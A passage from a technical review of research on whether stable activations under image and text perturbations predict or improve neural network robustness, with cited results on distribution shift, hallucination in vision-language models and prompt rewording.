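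Suppose one network's accuracy falls steadily from 100% to 50% as the change gets stronger, while another's drops to 50% at the slightest change and stays there. They would score the same on a test done only at full strength, but their Gi-scores are 0.17 and 0.50, respectively.

Schiff and colleagues used the score to predict the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. They tested 550 networks, divided into eight groups that each used one dataset and one type of architecture. The perturbation that worked best on average blended each picture with another from the same class, up to an equal mixture.

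The results are conditional mutual information values, which measure how much information a predictor adds about the gap beyond what the training settings provide. They cannot be compared with the 0.91 of Deng and colleagues, which is a correlation. The Gi-score averaged 21.4, against 17.5 for accuracy on equal mixtures alone. Blending the first layer's activations instead of the pixels gave an average of only 8.3. Even that version measures the effect on the network's answers, so none of the scores measures how far activations move.

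A second experiment came closer to testing new kinds of data than the first, which used ordinary test pictures. The researchers trained networks with no, partial or full augmentation and tested them on pictures altered over the full range of rotations, sideways shifts, vertical shifts or colour changes. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the Gi-score predicted the gap better than either average accuracy over the curve or accuracy on randomly altered training pictures. Because the method never uses the new data, it can predict the effects only of changes that a researcher knows how to simulate.

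### What clean accuracy already predicts

A developer usually knows a network's accuracy on an ordinary labelled test set (its clean accuracy), so ranking networks by activation sensitivity is useful only if it improves on clean accuracy as a predictor of errors on new data. That is hard, because clean accuracy is already a strong predictor. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet classifiers on unmodified photographs from new sources. Among the 78 networks with ordinary training, clean accuracy explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new test set built to reproduce the original (r² = 1.00 after rounding). It explained 95% of the variation on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and 95% and 83% on two sets of video frames.

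To isolate what clean accuracy leaves unexplained, they define

effective robustness = accuracy on the new data − accuracy expected from the clean score

The expected value comes from a curve fitted to the ordinary networks. If networks that score 80% on clean pictures typically score 68% on the new ones, a network that scores 80% and 71% has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

On ImageNetV2, Deng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.868 between accuracy and invariance to the removal of colour. Invariance therefore explained about 75% of the variation in accuracy, less than clean accuracy did in the study by Taori and colleagues. The comparison is rough because 50 of the 150 networks that Deng and colleagues tested had learned from extra data, and such networks sometimes depart from the usual relation between clean and shifted accuracy. A fairer test would correlate effective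 invariance with effective robustness. Deng and colleagues correlated it with accuracy instead, so their result does not establish that invariance improves a ranking of networks based on clean accuracy.

However, clean accuracy cannot predict which of several new datasets a network will classify least accurately, because the network's clean score is the same for all of them. Effective invariance is more clearly useful here, since it correlated with accuracy at above 0.90 across the corrupted test sets of ImageNet-C for each of six networks.

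### From artificial corruptions to real ones

Most measurements of activation sensitivity use artificial changes, such as computer-generated blur, so their usefulness depends partly on whether stability under those changes carries over to naturally collected data. Taori and colleagues found little sign that robustness carries over in this way. Among networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with average accuracy on artificial corruptions and −0.05 with resistance to adversarial attack.

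Some individual corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted accuracy on new datasets better than the average across corruptions did. But training on brightened or blurred pictures did not give networks substantial effective robustness to those datasets, so the correlation did not mean that making a network tolerate blur would help it on new data.

Effective robustness also depends on the type of natural shift. On artworks and other renditions of ImageNet objects, a network trained with two strong augmentation methods had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Of the natural shifts, the small differences between neighbouring video frames are most like a benign perturbation. Taori and colleagues scored each network on the worst frame near a chosen one. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on the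 other. But adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and the adversarially trained ResNet50 networks were still less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinary version, by 8.5 points on the first collection and 0.7 on the second.

Later work on driving scenes appears more encouraging. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) took segmentation networks trained on clear-weather street scenes and compared each network's score on artificially corrupted scenes with its score on photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

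| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to what it can predict. The overall correlation of 0.759 is compatible with the 0.24 found for ImageNet because Agnihotri and colleagues did not adjust the scores for performance in clear weather, and a generally better network tends to do better on both artificially and naturally corrupted scenes. Their result supports using artificial corruptions to choose among networks, but it does not show whether testing on those corruptions provides more information than a clear-weather test would.

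### Flagging single answers

To decide which scans to send to a doctor, the hospital needs a measure that separates a single network's right answers from its wrong ones, and a ranking doesn't do that.

In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (November 2025) tested whether stable answers are more often correct. They gave each vision-language model 27 altered versions of every picture, using much the same shifts, crops, rotations, resizing and pasted text as Wani and colleagues. In one example, shifting a photograph by two pixels changed a model's answer about whether it showed two monarch butterflies. The results below come from NaturalBench, a collection of 7,600 simple questions about photographs, though they tested Gemini and GPT-4o on only the first 560 pictures.

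| Model | Flip rate | Pictures with at least one flip |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 4% | 23% |
| InternVL | 6% | 32% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 7% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 7% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 9% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 93% |

Pasted text, which is not a harmless change, accounts for most of GPT-4o's instability. It changed the answer for 92% of pictures, while sideways shifts changed it for 19%.

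The larger Qwen model answered 78.7% of the original questions correctly. Among the 71% of questions for which no change to the picture altered the answer, it was right 88% of the time. For the rest, it must have been right about (78.7 − 0.71 × 88)/0.29 = 56% of the time. Flagging every unstable answer would therefore mean checking 29% of the answers and would catch about 60% of the errors. (The table implies that 64% of questions were stable instead of 71%, which would raise the 56% to 62% but leave the share of errors caught at about 60%.)

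In the other 40% of errors, the answers were stable. This can happen when a network relies on a misleading cue that the perturbation doesn't change. For example, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a network on cats with red patches and dogs with blue ones. Rotating a picture of a cat with a blue patch leaves the patch blue, so the network might answer "dog" at every angle.

### Does stability add anything to confidence?

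Unstable answers also tend to be uncertain. In the study by Rosenfeld and colleagues, stability under image changes had a 0.76 correlation with the model's confidence. A doctor might therefore find many of the same errors by checking the least confident answers, which takes one pass through the network instead of 28. To show that stability adds information beyond confidence, researchers would have to find that it still separates right answers from wrong ones among equally confident answers.

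*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) compares consistency and confidence directly in convolutional networks, vision transformers and ensembles, on everyday and medical images. It measures consistency by how often the predicted label stays the same under perturbation and how far the top probability moves. On clean data, consistency detected errors less well on average than the highest softmax probability in every family of networks. The paper's theory also predicts that consistency is largely redundant on clean data, meaning that it catches few errors that confidence misses. The paper recommends using confidence or the margin on clean data and saving consistency checks for cases where confidence has become unreliable, such as under adversarial attack.

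Distribution shift might be another such case. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), most methods for estimating accuracy without labels use only the outputs of the network under test, and become less reliable as a shift biases that network's predictions. The paper addresses this by adding a second, more widely trained model. Stability measured on the network under test may suffer from the same bias.

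An experiment by Rosenfeld and colleagues suggests that other models can help predict a model's errors. They trained a linear classifier to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash would answer a question correctly, using only the stability of smaller, open models on the same question. The classifier selected 40% of Gemini's correct answers when the threshold was set so that 92% of the selected answers were correct. Selecting by Gemini's own confidence found 21% at the same precision. The comparison favours stability somewhat, because the classifier learned from labelled examples and combined several models, while the confidence came from one. The experiment also doesn't show whether the smaller models' confidence would have worked equally well.

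The same study provides only indirect evidence about activations. Perturbations that changed the answer moved the activations further at every layer than those that didn't, but for changes to the picture the difference was smaller in the last layers. This comparison doesn't test whether activation sensitivity predicts errors, because it groups answers by whether they changed, not by whether they were correct.

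### Which layers notice the shift?

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, looked inside the network and compared how far a shift moves the data at each layer. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution.) They take training and test pictures from the same group, such as blond men in a collection of portraits, and calculate

sensitivity = |1 − D(training, test) / D(training, training)|

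Here D is the average squared Euclidean distance between pictures from the two sets. If D is 100 among the training pictures and 130 between training and test pictures, the sensitivity is 0.30. A sensitivity of 0 means test pictures are as far from training pictures as training pictures are from one another.

The layer just before the readout was more sensitive than earlier layers, especially for groups that were rare in the training data. Uselis and Oh found a similar pattern for artificial corruptions. They then trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations, leaving the network unchanged, to test whether the earlier layers also allow more accurate classification. The table shows the percentage-point difference in accuracy between the best earlier layer and the last one.

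| Shifted data | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | +16.8 | +1.1 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | +1.6 | −0.2 |

In the coloured-digit data, colour predicted the label better than the digit's shape did during training, but it was useless in the test. If the last layer specialised in colour, that would explain the ResNet's large gain. On unshifted data, the last layer was usually still the best layer or close to it.

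These gains are optimistic estimates of what a developer could achieve, because the classifiers learned from labelled examples of the shifted data and the researchers picked the best layer using the test pictures. When the classifiers learned only from ordinary pictures, the gain on corrupted CIFAR-10 was 2 to 5 points, and choosing the layer still required some labelled, shifted pictures. The best earlier layer still beat the last one when the researchers reduced every layer of a ResNet18 to 512 numbers, scoring 74.6% on corrupted CIFAR-10 compared with 69.9%, so the larger number of activations in earlier layers does not explain their advantage.

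Uselis and Oh also measured how much the distribution of each unit's activations changed under corruption. Classifiers trained on layers with larger changes were less accurate, though they excluded one layer from the CIFAR-10 analysis. This result links activation changes to errors more directly than the output-based studies do, but the comparison is between layers within a network, not between different networks or individual images.

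### Why the deepest layer can be both more and less stable

These results seem to conflict with the SEIS experiments, in which invariance to small rotations, shifts and changes of size was highest in the deepest layer, but the transformations differ. Training encourages a classifier to ignore a dog's position, but it can also encourage it to rely on a colour or background that usually accompanies the label. Activations in the deepest layer can therefore stay stable when the dog moves and still change a lot when the usual background is removed.

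The measures also differ in that SEIS compares each picture with its own altered copy, whereas Uselis and Oh compare whole sets of pictures. If a change made two test pictures swap representations, each picture's representation would have moved a long way, but the set and its distance from the training pictures would stay the same.

The choice of baseline can even reverse the order of two layers. Uselis and Oh divide by the distance within a group, not by the control distance between unrelated pictures. Training tends to pull pictures of one class together in the last layer and push different classes apart. Suppose that a shift adds the same amount to the squared distances in both layers:

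| | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a group | 100 | 20 |
| Squared distance between unrelated pictures | 200 | 400 |
| Increase due to the shift | 20 | 20 |
| Increase relative to the group | 20% | 100% |
| Increase relative to unrelated pictures | 10% | 5% |

The last layer is five times as sensitive as the middle one when measured against the group baseline, but half as sensitive when measured against the control distance. We would need to test which baseline better predicts errors, because an error also depends on whether the change in activations crosses a boundary in the readout.

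### Activations together with weights

The effect of an activation on the next layer depends on the weight that multiplies it. An activation of 10 with a weight of 0.01 contributes 0.1, while an activation of 1 with a weight of 2 contributes 2. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Khaitan and Banerjee, 2026) therefore studies the products of activations and weights in fully connected layers. It marks a connection as significant when its product is large compared with a threshold based on the sum of all the products entering the same unit. For each class, it records how often each connection is significant, then uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much these frequencies differ between classes.

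This separation rose when a network learned real labels and stayed low when it memorised random ones. In InceptionV3, a convolutional ImageNet classifier, it was 0.008 before training, 0.012 after training on random labels and 0.365 after training on real ones. When the network trained on real labels was shown artworks and other renditions of the same objects, the separation fell to 0.064. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.28 on the CIFAR-10 test pictures to 0.19 on a new set made to resemble them and 0.12 on pictures from a different collection.

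Activations alone did not give such a consistent pattern. In one comparison, the separation between classes was measured by energy distance, which is based on Euclidean distances between activations. It was 13.6 in the untrained InceptionV3, 15.7 in the normally trained one and 29.6 in the one that had memorised random labels. In ResNet50 and a vision transformer, training on real labels lowered this separation. Including the weights was not enough by itself, because a measure based on the average products, without the significance threshold, also failed.

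Khaitan and Banerjee did not test whether their measure predicts accuracy, either across networks or for single pictures. The measure also compares classes with one another instead of a picture with its altered copy, so its failure without the weights does not rule out activation sensitivity as a predictor. Their supporting claim that the patterns within each class become less random with training is doubtful, because their figures for entropy, a measure of randomness, rise from 0.04 to 0.30 in InceptionV3. They recommend the method for diagnosing how a network represents its classes but not for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because the patterns for shifted pictures were often close to those for ordinary ones.

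## Does training for stable activations make a network more robust?

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that were already trained, in which stable activations and accurate answers may have a common cause. Researchers can test the link more directly by rewarding a network during training for keeping its activations stable, then checking whether its answers become more robust. The result is convincing only if a comparison network is trained on the same images without that reward. The test should also include kinds of changes that were absent from both networks' training, since a network may do well on familiar changes simply because it was trained on them.

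### Rewarding the right answer or the same activations

Data augmentation rewards a network for labelling transformed copies of its training pictures correctly. A stability loss also penalises the distance between the representations of a picture and its copy. For a picture x with label y and a transformed copy gx, training minimises

loss = ½ × [ℓ(x, y) + ℓ(gx, y)] + λ × |h(gx) − h(x)|²

Here ℓ is the label loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. h is the representation in a chosen layer, and λ is the weight of the penalty. When λ is 0, training is the same as ordinary augmentation.

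In the earlier two-unit example, a rotation changed the representation from (3, 4) to (4, 3). A readout that adds the two activations gives 7 both times, so augmentation creates no pressure to bring the two representations closer together. The penalty does, because the squared distance between them is 1² + 1² = 2. Augmentation can still stabilise activations as a side effect, as it seemed to in the SEIS experiments.

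*Squared ℓ₂ Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (2020) asks whether a network trained on transformed pictures still needs the penalty. *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (2022) finds that the penalty is important for learning representations that are invariant to the training transformations, and that squared Euclidean distance is the best choice of penalty. That finding doesn't settle whether the penalty helps with new transformations.

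### Why the penalty cannot work alone

The penalty reaches its minimum, zero, when h(gx) = h(x) for every picture. A layer can achieve this by giving the same activations, say (1, 1), for all pictures. This is called collapse, and it makes the network perfectly stable but unable to tell pictures apart.

The label loss discourages collapse. If the representation is constant, the readout has to give every picture the same probabilities. With ten equally common labels, the lowest label loss it can reach is −ln 0.1 = 2.30, by giving each label 10%. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 90% has a label loss of 0.11. If its representations move by a squared distance of 2 and λ is 0.1, the penalty adds 0.2, and the total of 0.31 is well below 2.30. But if λ is 2, the penalty adds 4, and the collapsed network has the lower total loss.

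Even with a small λ, a network can reduce the penalty just by shrinking its activations, which need not change its answers. For example, dividing every activation by ten cuts a penalty of 2 to 0.02. Dividing the penalty by the typical squared distance between different pictures' activations removes this loophole.

The label loss also lets the network give all pictures of dogs the same representation, as long as it differs from those of other classes. A new readout then couldn't learn to predict a dog's posture, because the representation would contain no information about it. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR reduce this risk by training the network to give different pictures different representations, even if they show the same kind of object.

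### Training for stability directly

In 2019, Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann, in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, tested how stable a classifier's activations become when it trains on transformed pictures. They trained a network with nine convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, using random affine transformations and changes in brightness and contrast. Their invariance score for a picture x and its copy gx is

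score = 1 − (squared distance from x to gx) / (average squared distance from x to the pictures in the test set)

A score of 1 means that the representation did not change. The ordinary network's representations were no more invariant than the pixels, even though the network had trained on transformed pictures. This seems to conflict with the SEIS experiments, in which invariance rose with depth, but those used a different score and a different set of transformations.

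Hernández-García and colleagues then put several transformed copies of each picture into every training batch and added a stability loss. This loss is the average squared distance between the activations for copies of the same picture, divided by the average for all pairs in the batch, so shrinking the activations doesn't lower it. The label loss had a weight of 0.9, and the layers' stability losses had a total weight of 0.1, with the last layer weighted ten times as heavily as the first.

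With this loss, invariance increased at every layer except the final readout layer. Training took about 10% longer. Test accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 91.5% for the ordinary network, a difference the researchers treat as negligible.

The experiment shows that a network can learn more stable activations without losing accuracy. It doesn't show that the network's answers became more robust, because the researchers report neither flip rates nor accuracy on transformed pictures. They also measured invariance with the same kinds of transformation they used in training.

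### Which new changes does augmentation help with?

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found that augmentation helps most with changes that resemble those used in training, even if the two have different names. In one experiment, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on motion blur, which the networks had not seen in training. Geometric augmentations improved accuracy, but colour augmentations did not. The geometric augmentations included overlaying several shifted copies of a picture, which looks much like motion blur.

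Mintun and colleagues measured how closely augmentations resemble corruptions using the last hidden layer of a separate network. For each augmentation or corruption, they averaged the shift in that layer's activations over 100 pictures, keeping the shift's direction as well as its length. They then measured the distance from a corruption's average shift to the nearest average shift among 100,000 randomly sampled augmentations. If blur shifts the activations by (2, 0) on average and the nearest augmentation shifts them by (2, 1), the distance is 1.

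They applied this measure to 512 augmentation schemes, built from every combination of nine basic transformations. The rank correlation between distance and error rate was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in the test set. Brightness was an exception, possibly because it varies a lot between ordinary pictures.

They used the closest sample instead of the average because a few similar training examples can be enough to keep error low. When they trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels), its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures had that noise.

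Mintun and colleagues then built new test sets from corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C and its CIFAR-10 counterpart. Augmentation methods designed for robustness did much worse on these sets, although some still beat ordinary training. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore be partly due to training on changes that resemble the test corruptions.

Gulshad and Smeulders (2021), in *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, report more encouraging results. They set the strength of each change so that it lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. They then trained a ResNet-152 on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, and afterwards on a mixture of clean pictures and copies with four kinds of change. The table compares its accuracy with that of the ordinary network on clean pictures.

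| Change in the test pictures | Used in training? | Difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | yes | −0.2 |
| Partial occlusion | yes | −0.6 |
| Gaussian noise | yes | −1.7 |
| Elastic distortion | yes | −3.1 |
| Gaussian blur | no | −3.6 |
| Wave distortion | no | −5.1 |

The network regained roughly 7 to 10 of the lost points on familiar changes and 5 to 6 on new ones. Transfer was less reliable for datasets with finer distinctions between classes. On three of them, including one of car models, training on elastic distortion did not help with Gaussian noise. Gulshad and Smeulders used only the label loss and did not measure the activations, so we cannot tell from their results whether greater stability caused the gains.

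### Stable features and hallucination

Vision-language models sometimes hallucinate, describing things that are not in the picture. In *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026) found that both the variance of the model's visual features and its hallucination rate rose as they altered pictures more strongly. They developed a training method, INFUSE, to make the features more stable.

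INFUSE leaves the image encoder unchanged and trains the projector, which converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. For each picture, it creates 100 copies with random parts hidden and averages their projected features into an anchor. If the copies' features vary independently, the anchor's typical error is 1/√100, or a tenth, of a single copy's. Training pulls the full picture's features towards this anchor and pushes them away from the features the projector produced one step earlier.

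The push discourages collapse. Let a be the cosine similarity between the current features and the anchor, and b their similarity to the earlier features. The loss for one picture is

loss = −ln[ exp(a/τ) / (exp(a/τ) + exp(b/τ)) ]

with τ = 0.07. If the projector gave the same features for every picture, a and b would both be 1 and the loss would be ln 2 = 0.69. Features with a = 0.95 and b = 0.90 have a lower loss, about 0.40. But the formula never compares one picture with another, so it doesn't directly reward the projector for keeping different pictures apart.

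In the same stage, INFUSE trains the language model to bring its answers closer to human-corrected ones and further from hallucinated ones. A later stage aligns the features of pictures with those of their descriptions. These are the shares of answers containing a hallucination on AMBER, a benchmark on which the models describe pictures:

| Model | Before training | After stabilisation | After both stages |
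|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.4% | 32.5% | 28.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 48.6% | 35.4% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.5% | 20.1% | 13.0% |

The reduction in the first stage did not come from the models describing less. LLaVA-1.6, for example, mentioned 61.0% of the objects in the pictures before stabilisation and 60.2% after, which also suggests that its visual features had not collapsed.

Sarker and colleagues take the first stage as evidence that unstable features contribute to hallucination, because training for stability lowered both the variance and the hallucination rate. The figures in the table don't isolate the effect of stability, since the first stage also trains the language model directly against hallucinated answers. Their comparison of the stage's two parts is a better test. Stabilising the visual features alone reduced hallucinations on two benchmarks, though by less than both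 parts together. Even this doesn't prove that stability was the cause, because training the projector may have improved its features in other ways.

Other training methods can also reduce hallucinations. CHiP, which trains on preferred and rejected answers, lowered LLaVA-1.6's hallucination rate to 25.7% using the same data, compared with 35.4% for the stabilisation stage alone.

The researchers prove that if the model's output changes smoothly with its visual features, stable features limit how much altering a picture can change the probability of a hallucination. They point out that the probability could still be high, since a model could hallucinate the same object consistently. The benchmark results show that the gains extend to new pictures, but not whether training on hidden regions also stabilises the features under rotation or blur.

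### Adding noise to the activations

Researchers can train later layers to tolerate changes in an earlier layer's activations, instead of making that earlier layer more stable. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* by adding random noise to the activations. They used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and a network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers.

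After training the network normally, they passed clean pictures and altered copies through it and recorded the differences in the second convolutional layer's activations. They calculated the covariance of these differences, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. Then they froze this layer and the one before it, added noise with the same covariance, and retrained the later layers on clean pictures.

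In the two-unit example, suppose that rotation changes the representation by (1, −1) or (−1, 1), equally often. Noise with the full covariance always raises one activation and lowers the other by the same amount, so the later layers learn to ignore changes along (1, −1), as the readout that adds the two activations does. Independent noise of the same total strength changes the representation in every direction, including those that distinguish the classes.

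The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs, with the noise based on the same kind of change as the test.

| Change | No noise | Independent noise | Full-covariance noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 28% | 30% | 63% |
| Motion blur | 30% | 29% | 64% |
| Lower contrast | 23% | 16% | 49% |
| Elastic distortion | 79% | 79% | 77% |

Independent noise of equal strength hardly helped, so the direction of the noise must account for most of the gains. This is good evidence that the way a change moves the activations affects robustness, but not that robustness requires stable activations. The first two layers were frozen, so rotation still moved their activations just as far, apart from the added noise, and the improvement came from the later layers.

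Noise based on one kind of change usually gave little or no protection against another, especially for rotation, motion blur and partial obstruction. The exceptions were similar changes, such as Gaussian and impulse noise, or snow and brightness. This fits the findings of Mintun and colleagues, because protection transfers between changes that move the activations in similar directions. The later layers were retrained only on clean pictures, but the method needs altered copies to calculate the noise, so its users must know in advance which change to expect.

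The adversarial results are less certain. When a network contains random noise, the gradient that an attack follows changes with each draw of the noise, so an attack that uses only one draw may fail by chance. A fair test averages the gradient over many draws. Preble and colleagues do not mention doing this, so their figures may overstate the network's resistance.

The study reports inconsistent accuracies under AutoPGD, a strong version of PGD. Its table gives 33% with full-covariance noise at strength 0.16, while the text gives 55% at 0.166. The lower figure fits better with the study's other results of about 55% at strength 0.10 and 25% at 0.18. Adversarial training protected the network better than the noise did, giving 74% accuracy rather than 57% under a PGD attack of strength 0.1.

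### Randomness combined with feedback

Dropout, an older way of adding randomness, sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. It may do little for robustness on its own. *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* (2022) reports that dropout did not substantially improve the accuracy of convolutional networks on noisy handwritten digits.

In *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models*, Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025) tested whether dropout works better in a network with feedback. They trained networks that process each picture in ten steps. In half of them, the last convolutional layer also sent its activations back to the first. They trained ten copies of each type, with and without dropout, and gave the networks with and without feedback nearly the same number of parameters.

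Networks with both feedback and dropout were the most accurate under strong random noise and adversarial perturbations. Feedback alone provided little benefit, according to idw's *Brain research* (2026), an October press release on the version published in the journal *Patterns*. Greco and colleagues trained only on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, so the accuracy gains extend to changes absent from training. But their noise and attack tests do not cover rotation, scaling or blur.

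The researchers created the attacks on a separate small network, which avoids the problem of random gradients. The attacks are also weaker, because they do not target the weaknesses of the network under test and use only a single step.

Greco and colleagues use "stability" to mean how steadily the information about the label increases as they read more units, which shows whether that information is spread widely. This stability was higher with dropout for noisy and adversarial pictures. The link to stable activations is indirect, because they did not measure how far a picture's representation moves when noise is added.

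They also suggest that feedback and dropout confine the activations to fewer independent directions. After feedback was combined with the incoming signal, dropout reduced the number of independent directions for clean and adversarial pictures but increased it for noisy ones. The networks were more robust in both tests, so this explanation does not fit the noise results well. Robustness and these properties of the activations improved together in some cases, but the experiment does not show that one caused the other.

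### Averaging over shifted copies

Averaging can stabilise a representation without any further training. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, shift the incoming picture by a few pixels in each direction and pass every copy through the network. They move the resulting feature maps back into line and average them:

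averaged features = (1/N) × Σ A_g φ(gx)

Here φ(gx) is the feature map of a shifted copy, A_g shifts that map back, and N is the number of shifts. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 copies. Because of aliasing, an adversarial perturbation affects each copy's features slightly differently. If these effects were unrelated, averaging would reduce their typical size to 1/√49, or a seventh.

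On CIFAR-10, averaging raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under a PGD attack from 48.2% to 56.1%, while its accuracy on clean images stayed at about 85%. When Lao and colleagues gave the attacker access to every shifted copy and its gradient, accuracy under attack fell to 53.6%, a loss of about a third of the gain.

This is stronger evidence that the representation matters than most of the training studies provide, because the network's weights and readout stay the same. The researchers also found that averaging features worked better than averaging final outputs over the same shifts, in a task that estimates how each point moves between two pictures. The gain could still come partly from other effects of averaging, such as clearer spatial detail, and not only from the features changing less under attack.

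The averaging step involves no training, so it was not trained on any of the changes in these tests. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, it recovered an average of 20.8% of the accuracy that a ResNet-50 had lost. If corruption had lowered accuracy from 90% to 70%, this would raise it to about 74%. The recovery was 34.4% for fog and 32.6% for defocus blur, but as low as 3.4% for some other corruptions. In the motion task, averaging recovered only 7.5% of the loss caused by snow and 3.7% of the loss caused by rain. Lao and colleagues note that weather violates the assumptions of their theory, so the expected reduction to a seventh does not apply there.

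## How do the activations of language models respond to rewording?

Researchers test language models by changing the wording or layout of text, much as they test image models by rotating or blurring images. A typo, an extra space, a synonym or a different sentence structure can leave the answer to a question unchanged. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer produces a vector of activations for every token, and the model predicts the next token from the last token's vector in the final layer.

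### What counts as a harmless change to text

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorts prompt changes into four groups. Word-level changes include typos, extra spaces and split or merged words. Padding puts spaces, line breaks or quotation marks around the prompt. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. Paraphrasing replaces words, restructures sentences or rewrites the question freely.

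Turning a photograph of a dog by ten degrees doesn't change what it shows, but paraphrasing a question can slightly change its meaning. For example, "Which drug usually helps?" and "Which drug can help?" may have different answers. Romanou and colleagues count a change as harmless if it keeps the correct answer and removes no information needed to find it. A language model judged samples of every kind of change, and experts also checked the riskiest kinds. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the change preserved all the crucial information.

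Stricter criteria can give a very different result. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI to help audit six published families of rewrites on 100 questions, checking details such as negation, quantities and conditions. The audit accepted all 100 rewrites in two families, 61 in another and none in the other three. These labels are preliminary, but they show that published rewrites are not necessarily benign.

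The other difficulty is that sentences of different lengths have no matching positions. "How many legs has a spider?" has six words and "What number of legs does a spider have?" has eight, so comparing the fourth token of each would be meaningless. *LinguaMap* (2026), which compares translations, averages all the token vectors in each text. Averaging can hide differences. For example, a text with token vectors (4, 0) and (0, 2) has the same average, (2, 1), as one with (3, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3).

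Hu and colleagues compare activations at the last token of each prompt, just before the model answers. Those activations are also an incomplete representation of the prompt, because later layers can still use information from the other tokens.

### Paraphrases become more alike with depth

According to *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026), the representations of two paraphrases have low similarity in the early layers and high similarity in the middle layers. Randomly paired sentences have a similarity of 0 at every layer, so the rise does not come from all sentences becoming more alike. A plausible explanation is that early layers mostly reflect the words, and later layers combine them into a meaning.

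*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares how two models represent the same set of sentences. Their agreement was 0.47 when both received the original sentences, 0.44 when one received paraphrases, and 0.22 when one received the words in scrambled order. In the first layer, scrambled sentences agreed with the originals better than paraphrases did, but the reverse was true in deeper layers.

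Layout can affect a model's activations even when the meaning is the same. *TokDrift* (2025) compares code before and after harmless rewrites, which can change how a model splits the code into tokens. The representations were usually similar in the middle layers and less similar at the output, but after some spacing changes the similarity stayed low even in the middle layers.

### How much accuracy do models lose?

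Romanou and colleagues tested models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. For each group of changes, they took the change that lowered accuracy most on each set and averaged these losses over the six sets. The table gives these averages in percentage points.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
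| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average loss from three such changes was 2.8 points, and still 2.4 points when the model reasoned step by step. Paraphrasing lowered scores little, except for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions easier by standardising their language. Both commercial models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

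The study measures how much of the variation in correctness comes from wording, but doesn't report flip rates. Suppose a model always answers one question correctly and answers a second correctly in half of its versions. Its overall accuracy is 75%, so the variance of correctness is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variance within the first question is 0 and within the second is 0.25, which averages to 0.125. Wording therefore accounts for 0.125/0.1875 ≈ 67% of the variance.

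The measured share was about half in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These figures are upper limits, because each model answered each version only once and some answers may have changed by chance.

### Why direction explained more than size

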